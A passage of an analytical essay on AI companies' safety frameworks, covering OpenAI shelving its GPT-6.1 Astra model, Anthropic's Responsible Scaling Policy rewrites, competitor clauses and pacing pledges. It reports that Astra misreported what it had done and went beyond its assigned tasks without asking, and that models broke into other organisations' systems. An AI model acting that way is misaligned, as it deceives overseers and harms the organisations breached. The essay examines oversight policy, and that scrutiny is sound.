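The second incident also offers a rare chance to compare a stated rule with practice. In August OpenAI had said that if its monitoring system found a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Mint reported that in September the system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If the alert was for a likely violation of this kind, OpenAI missed the deadline it had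 announced a month earlier.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for yet another reason. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its assigned task without asking, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, which the Wall Street Journal did not name.

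OpenAI did not present this as the result of crossing a capability threshold. The problem was how the model behaved, and OpenAI's thresholds mainly concern what a model can do. The delay was still indirectly connected to capabilities, because OpenAI had said that month that a model with Astra's hacking abilities must meet a very high standard of alignment, which a less honest successor would have had trouble meeting. But customers also dislike a product that misreports its own work, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to wait.

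These decisions show that OpenAI could interrupt some of its most valuable work for days or weeks while its rivals carried on, so a short voluntary pause looks more practical than many people had assumed. They are weaker evidence that the framework worked, because it was meant to make OpenAI act before something went wrong, and OpenAI stopped only afterwards. The incidents may also have changed OpenAI's practice more than any threshold had. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a system in which a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI had also decided to train its frontier models without live internet access.

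### Late reports and unkept promises

Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in the spring of 2025, when Google DeepMind's framework was supposed to be in operation. Google may well have run the tests on time, but people outside the company couldn't use the report to judge whether the model was safe before it was released. Writing up finished tests should not take long, and it demands much less of a company than pausing.

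xAI's release of Grok 4 without a system card that July is a more serious case, because the public had no account of its safety testing at all. It did not clearly breach xAI's draft framework, which did not cover current models, but it did fall short of the openness that xAI had promised in Seoul.

The broadest evidence about such promises concerns those that companies made to the White House in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments, using only what the companies had made public. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%.

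The study does not measure compliance with safety frameworks, and a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it would have scored badly. Companies can have legitimate reasons to keep security measures private. Still, security is expensive and outsiders can barely inspect it, so decoupling is especially likely there. Security was also the part of Anthropic's and OpenAI's High-level safeguards that outsiders found hardest to assess.

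Disclosure doesn't always show what developers did, either. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted a critic who pointed out that even when companies claimed to have tested their models thoroughly by attacking them, nobody outside knew the results or exactly what the companies had been looking for.

### Early and late adopters

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and all three have since strengthened their safeguards because of what a model might be able to do. Of the companies that published later, xAI had the most visible failure. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have no comparable public case of restricting a model because of a threshold. This fits Tolbert and Zucker's finding that early adopters tend to have a problem that the reform addresses.

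However, the early adopters also build some of the most capable models, so they would reach a threshold first even if every company took its framework equally seriously. A late adopter with weaker models may not have needed to act yet. Google's late report also shows that adopting a framework early doesn't guarantee good conduct, and Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 without having a framework. There are too few cases to separate the effect of a company's commitment from the effect of its models' strength.

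Self-reporting makes the question even harder to answer. Whenever a model reached a threshold, its developer had written the threshold, chosen the tests, interpreted the results and decided what to do. Outsiders learned of the danger from the company's announcement. If a company wrongly concluded that a model was below a threshold, or stopped testing too early to find out, it would probably announce nothing and the case would go uncounted. The known cases are therefore likely to make the frameworks look more effective than they are.

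In the precautionary cases of 2025 and early 2026, the companies could add safeguards and still release their models. Astra is the best evidence that a developer will also report bad news when the consequences for the company are greater, but OpenAI was under intense scrutiny at the time and had already started rebuilding its security. No company is yet known to have declared that a model crossed a threshold, admitted that it lacked adequate safeguards, and stopped until it had developed them.

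Outsiders can't always tell even who is doing the testing. OpenAI originally assigned its preparedness team to run the tests on which its risk ratings depend. In August 2026, while OpenAI was deciding whether to rate Astra Critical, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team the month before. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

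## Did later weakening of the commitments also spread?

A developer can rewrite a promise it finds too burdensome before having to keep it. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it removed the pause commitment from its RSP. If other companies had adopted frameworks mainly for their reputations, they should have felt freer to loosen them once Anthropic, which started the practice, had done so. But Anthropic had been loosening its RSP since 2024, and at least one rival had already adopted a similar way out, the competitor clause.

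### How the competitor clause widened

In 2023 Anthropic gave itself much less room to loosen its restrictions than METR had proposed. It could do so only in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer and, as Williams and Freund point out, only where AI itself would help defend against the catastrophe. Anthropic dropped the emergency requirement in October 2024. OpenAI gave itself a similar right in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. Meta's and Google DeepMind's policies contain wording that can have much the same effect, though neither company presents it as a competitor clause.

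| Text | When the developer may relax | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, September 2023 | Others continue without equivalent protections | Exhaust other remedies; tell staff, board and authorities that scaling is no longer safe |
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangers the world | Admit the overall risk; press the US government to regulate |
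| OpenAI version 2, April 2025 | A rival has a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm this; announce the change; do not meaningfully raise the overall risk; stay more protective than the rival |
| Meta, 2025 | A model does not "uniquely" enable an attack, for instance because a rival's model already does | None, because the comparison is part of the threshold |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A model's security matches that of similarly capable models | None; this is one example of an acceptable risk |

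OpenAI may have taken its clause from Anthropic's October 2024 revision, which also introduced Safeguard Reports to set out the evidence that Anthropic's protections work. Six months later, OpenAI announced its own Safeguards Reports in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI seems to have taken both a useful procedure and a way to relax its commitments from Anthropic's revision, although both companies could have got the clause from METR.

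Suppose two companies, North and South, have each promised to release a model that could help with a biological weapon only if its safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests. South then releases its model with safeguards that stop only 80%. Attackers can now use South's model, while North's stricter safeguards still annoy some of its honest customers. Under Anthropic's 2024 clause, North might lower its standard to 80% on the grounds that this would add little risk.

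North might add more risk than it thinks by blocking 80% of these requests instead of 99%. If the two companies' safeguards fail independently, an attacker who tries a request on both models succeeds about 21% of the time with North at 99% and 36% of the time with North at 80%. The added risk is small only if the same requests tend to get past both companies' safeguards.

South may have been planning to fix its safeguards, but it now has less reason to, because its rival is at 80 and its own policy contains the same clause. Each company can truthfully cite the other as justification. The 2024 wording also covered a rival that was only about to cross a threshold, so both could relax because they expected the other to, before either had released anything.

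OpenAI's conditions limit this. North would have to confirm that South had really gone ahead, and its own safeguards would have to stop at least 81 requests in 100. But South would still largely set North's standard. If South's safeguards stopped only 10 requests in 100, North could in principle go down to 11, unless North concluded that this would meaningfully raise the overall risk.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

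In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic still called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 has no such commitment. Anthropic instead separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to the industry |
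|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams to make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; warn policymakers about specific threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's fourth level |
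| Commit sabotage using its access to an important organisation, such as an AI company | Report on its abilities, its behaviour and how staff monitor it | Make a strong argument that it will not do so |
| Automate AI research, or speed it up dramatically | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, assess alignment, publish Risk Reports | Make the argument even for attackers backed by top states and for malicious insiders, up to the chief executive |

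RAND's fourth level would protect a model's weights from theft by states. Anthropic had previously implied that it would reach this level alone or stop. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic didn't remove any safeguard that was already in place. They say it used to start with strict requirements that it could lower if its rivals were lax, and now starts with weaker ones that it will raise if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

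Some promises to delay remain in an appendix on competitors, but they apply only to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors can make that argument and Anthropic can't yet match them.

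Under the second of these promises, North and South might both be willing to return to 99, but neither would have to go first. A third company with poor safeguards would release them both from the promise. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said this part of the policy signalled intentions and did not try to solve the coordination problem.

Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that was significantly better than its own, if doing so would cost no more than it had cost the rival. This is the reverse of a competitor clause, because a careful rival would raise Anthropic's standard. However, Anthropic would not necessarily delay a model while catching up.

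The new Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not regard as binding. The goals include finding jailbreaks more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders it offers rewards to, and drafting a "regulatory ladder" of laws that become stricter as the risks grow. Anthropic said it would try not to weaken a goal just because it had failed to reach it.

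Anthropic's Risk Reports have stricter requirements than the safety reports that developers normally publish with a new model. Every three to six months, Anthropic must describe the risk from all its public models and from internal models that pose significant additional risk, such as those it uses for large-scale autonomous research. It must say how much danger remains after its safeguards and why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because it expects rivals to create the danger anyway, it must compare itself with those rivals and report what it has done to get governments to act. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

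Anthropic kept the part of METR's original clause that required a company to admit it was proceeding in dangerous conditions, but dropped the presumption that the company would otherwise stop. Anthropic has to send a Risk Report to an outside reviewer only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that a researcher could not judge the conclusions.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

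Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and version 3.4 was still the latest listed in METR's *Published company policies* that November.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Defines the AI research threshold as a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity; states that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
| 3.2, 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
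| 3.3, 26 May | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; adjusts updates between Risk Reports |
| 3.4, 8 July | Revises the AI research threshold again; cuts the guaranteed readership of unredacted reports to 200 employees; requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a report |

Version 3.2 made outside review somewhat more likely, since the Trust can now ask for it before a model becomes highly capable. The statement about pausing changed little, though by version 3.4 Anthropic had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises did not cover. This addition is reassuring only to people who already trust Anthropic's judgement.

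The changes to the AI research threshold could matter more. Version 3.4 measures overall progress, so a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools double the speed of research while progress from other sources slows by the same amount. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, and a steady overall pace would be some reason to expect that pace to continue. This aim is sensible, but rapid self-improvement would be hard to observe until it was under way. In version 3.0, the threshold also determined when outside review became compulsory and when the promises to delay applied, so a threshold that is crossed later can postpone those obligations.

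### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic had expected that reaching a threshold would give it convincing evidence of danger to show governments and rivals. Instead it found itself in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a large laboratory trial of whether its models helped people with biology, but the results were unclear, and stronger models already existed by the time such studies finished. Without clear evidence that its models were dangerous, Anthropic had a weak case for asking other companies to stop.

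Anthropic also said that the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that some of the later safeguards might be impossible without collective action. RAND had judged that its fifth and highest security level was not currently possible, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Anthropic could have made its own higher levels easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

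Another reason Karnofsky gave was that an unreachable standard put pressure on the company's own risk assessments. He also thought a pause by one company would backfire, because in the political climate of early 2026 it would make Anthropic look alarmist, and some rivals not far behind would treat it as an opportunity to raise money and hire. He said a company in the lead is best placed to propose that everyone slow down. He could imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but did not trust himself to define them in advance.

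The rewrite came at a convenient time for Anthropic, two weeks after it concluded on 10 February that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 removed that threshold. Under the earlier policy, if a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own.

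One employee later said that staff had been able to read early discussions of such a rewrite since January 2025, so Opus 4.6 can't have prompted it. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 before its policy required one. Still, the change meant that Anthropic no longer had to make a judgement that was getting harder with every model.

Anthropic had also made smaller retreats. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define each safety level before building models that needed the level below. In May, the month it first used ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. This settled the dispute among its staff in favour of the easier reading. Anthropic argued that the relevant danger came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft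 to give them that access. The argument is plausible, but outsiders will naturally be suspicious because the policy changed in the month it first became demanding.

### Was it a broken promise?

Oliver Habryka had complained in 2023 that supporters were defending an ideal policy nobody had written. He now said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and that some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state hackers. In his view, a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

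Karnofsky replied that he had always seen these policies as a route to regulation and had always mentioned escape clauses. Habryka accepted this about Karnofsky but not about the colleagues he had spoken to. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the RSP by quoting its bold-type commitment to pause, said he had meant only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that they would never move.

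Habryka's argument is the stronger one. Anthropic did reserve the right to amend its policy, but people had good reason to expect it to adjust the safeguards, not to remove the consequence for lacking them. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that the company and its staff had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this deserved criticism. Habryka nevertheless thought the old policy had been unworkable from the start, and that Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still face consequences for breaking its word.

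Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly instead of quietly breaking a rule just before a launch. His main objection was that the old promise had worked because people would be angry if Anthropic broke it, and a list of aspirations would not produce the same anger. He also pointed out that the 2024 clause had applied only when another developer had reached a dangerous level first or was about to, and that Anthropic could now be the first to reach one. He expected "you should see the other guy" to become an excuse for almost any release, and he thought Anthropic's reasoning would make other companies less willing to make sacrifices of their own.

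Karnofsky answered that a promise drives work only when staff think they can keep it, and that they had thought so about jailbreaks but not about security against states. A list of achievable goals might therefore get more done. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of its goals by launching its security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. These were among the easier goals, since a company can start a project without knowing whether it will succeed. Harder goals, such as outperforming outside jailbreakers, will test his claim better.

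Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to accept it. They thought Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept it but used the competitor clause to avoid pausing, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option because the second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. They had never thought a pause was likely. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval for the most capable models, and they objected that it would mostly be evaluating itself.

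Anthropic defended its position on outside review by saying that no established organisations did this kind of work. Karnofsky hoped that a promise to require review later would encourage some to form, and said a voluntary review of the first Risk Report was already under way. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could do more to help such organisations form, for example by committing to work with them. They also thought a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for the regulation that would solve it.

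METR's Chris Painter raised a concern that none of these replies addresses. Fixed thresholds at least created a point at which someone had to stop and decide. Without them, he told TIME, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Regular Risk Reports schedule when Anthropic looks at the danger, but they don't set a level at which it has to act.

### Did rivals follow?

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would treat the rewrite as permission to weaken their own frameworks. OpenAI was the rival best placed to do so, since it had already adopted a competitor clause. Three months after Anthropic's change, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In August 2026 it applied the framework's strictest rule to Astra and held back some internal work until it had better controls, which was much the kind of obligation Anthropic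 had just given up.

Later that month OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connected the decision to Astra's approach to the Critical threshold. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI said it was not responding only to the break-in, and that its models were now approaching or crossing thresholds it had largely written in 2023. It planned to monitor models throughout their development, add safeguards earlier, and use more computing power to understand how its models reason.

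Both companies reopened their frameworks when their models came close to the old thresholds, but Anthropic loosened what it would have to do next, while OpenAI mostly described tighter controls. The incident probably accounts for much of this difference, because OpenAI had just had to explain how its models broke into another company and could hardly have announced weaker rules that month. If OpenAI's rewritten framework broadens its right to adjust its safeguards to a rival's, then OpenAI will also have loosened its commitments.

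In November OpenAI described another change, the use of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's staff will have to provide stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and the company expects this to slow its releases, according to IT之家. OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

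Safety cases resemble the "strong argument" in Anthropic's version 3.0. Anthropic found it too rigid to list the controls that a future model would need, so it now describes what a developer should be able to argue. Its 2024 revision had already drawn on safety-case methods, so OpenAI may have been influenced by Anthropic, or by the many people who had recommended the method to both companies. OpenAI says it will require these arguments of itself, whereas Anthropic only recommends them to the industry at the higher levels, although it expects to meet some of them. OpenAI's position is stricter on paper, provided that someone other than the team that wants to release the model decides whether the argument is good enough.

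OpenAI's expensive monitoring of Astra could also test Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards. If the monitoring works well, Anthropic should make a significant effort to do at least as well, unless that would cost Anthropic more than it costs OpenAI.

Risk Reports had not spread by early 2026, when Williams and Freund found that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to go ahead in a structured way. Companies may be writing something similar for regulators, however, because California requires regular summaries of catastrophic risk and the European Code requires reports on safety and security. Williams and Freund thought the contents of these documents broadly matched those of Risk Reports. If so, the law could spread most of what is in a Risk Report without spreading Anthropic's voluntary practice of publishing it.

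It is not clear whether Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI have changed their frameworks in response to Anthropic. Some of them had few commitments to weaken. According to METR, Amazon and xAI had no conditions for halting development, and those of Google DeepMind and Meta were loose. Microsoft had made the clearest promise of the five to pause, so a change to that promise would be the best evidence that Anthropic's retreat had spread. Such a change might be easy to miss if Microsoft kept its voluntary policy separate from its legal one, as Anthropic does.

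### A promise that OpenAI matched within days

In September 2026, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

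In 2023 OpenAI had taken 90 days to publish its framework and had deliberately avoided Anthropic's name for the idea. This time Altman answered a rival's proposal in public within days, so there is no need to infer influence from similar wording. The episode is also in tension with Anthropic's argument for the February rewrite, which was that it couldn't commit to the strictest safeguards alone because others would not follow. Here it made a promise alone, and its main rival followed at once.

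But the two promises would constrain the companies to very different degrees. Giving an evaluator office space and system access does not stop a training run, and Altman did not promise to slow OpenAI down by any particular amount. Both companies were also under heavy scrutiny after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, so refusing outside inspection would have looked bad. This is close to what we would expect if companies were responding to reputational pressure, since the promise that spread first was visible and easy to keep.

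The pledge's value will depend on what the evaluators can see and whether they can publish it. Anthropic's RSP already allows reviewers of its Risk Reports to criticise the company publicly, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. If OpenAI gave its embedded evaluators the same freedom, they could provide a check that its framework has so far left largely to management and the board.
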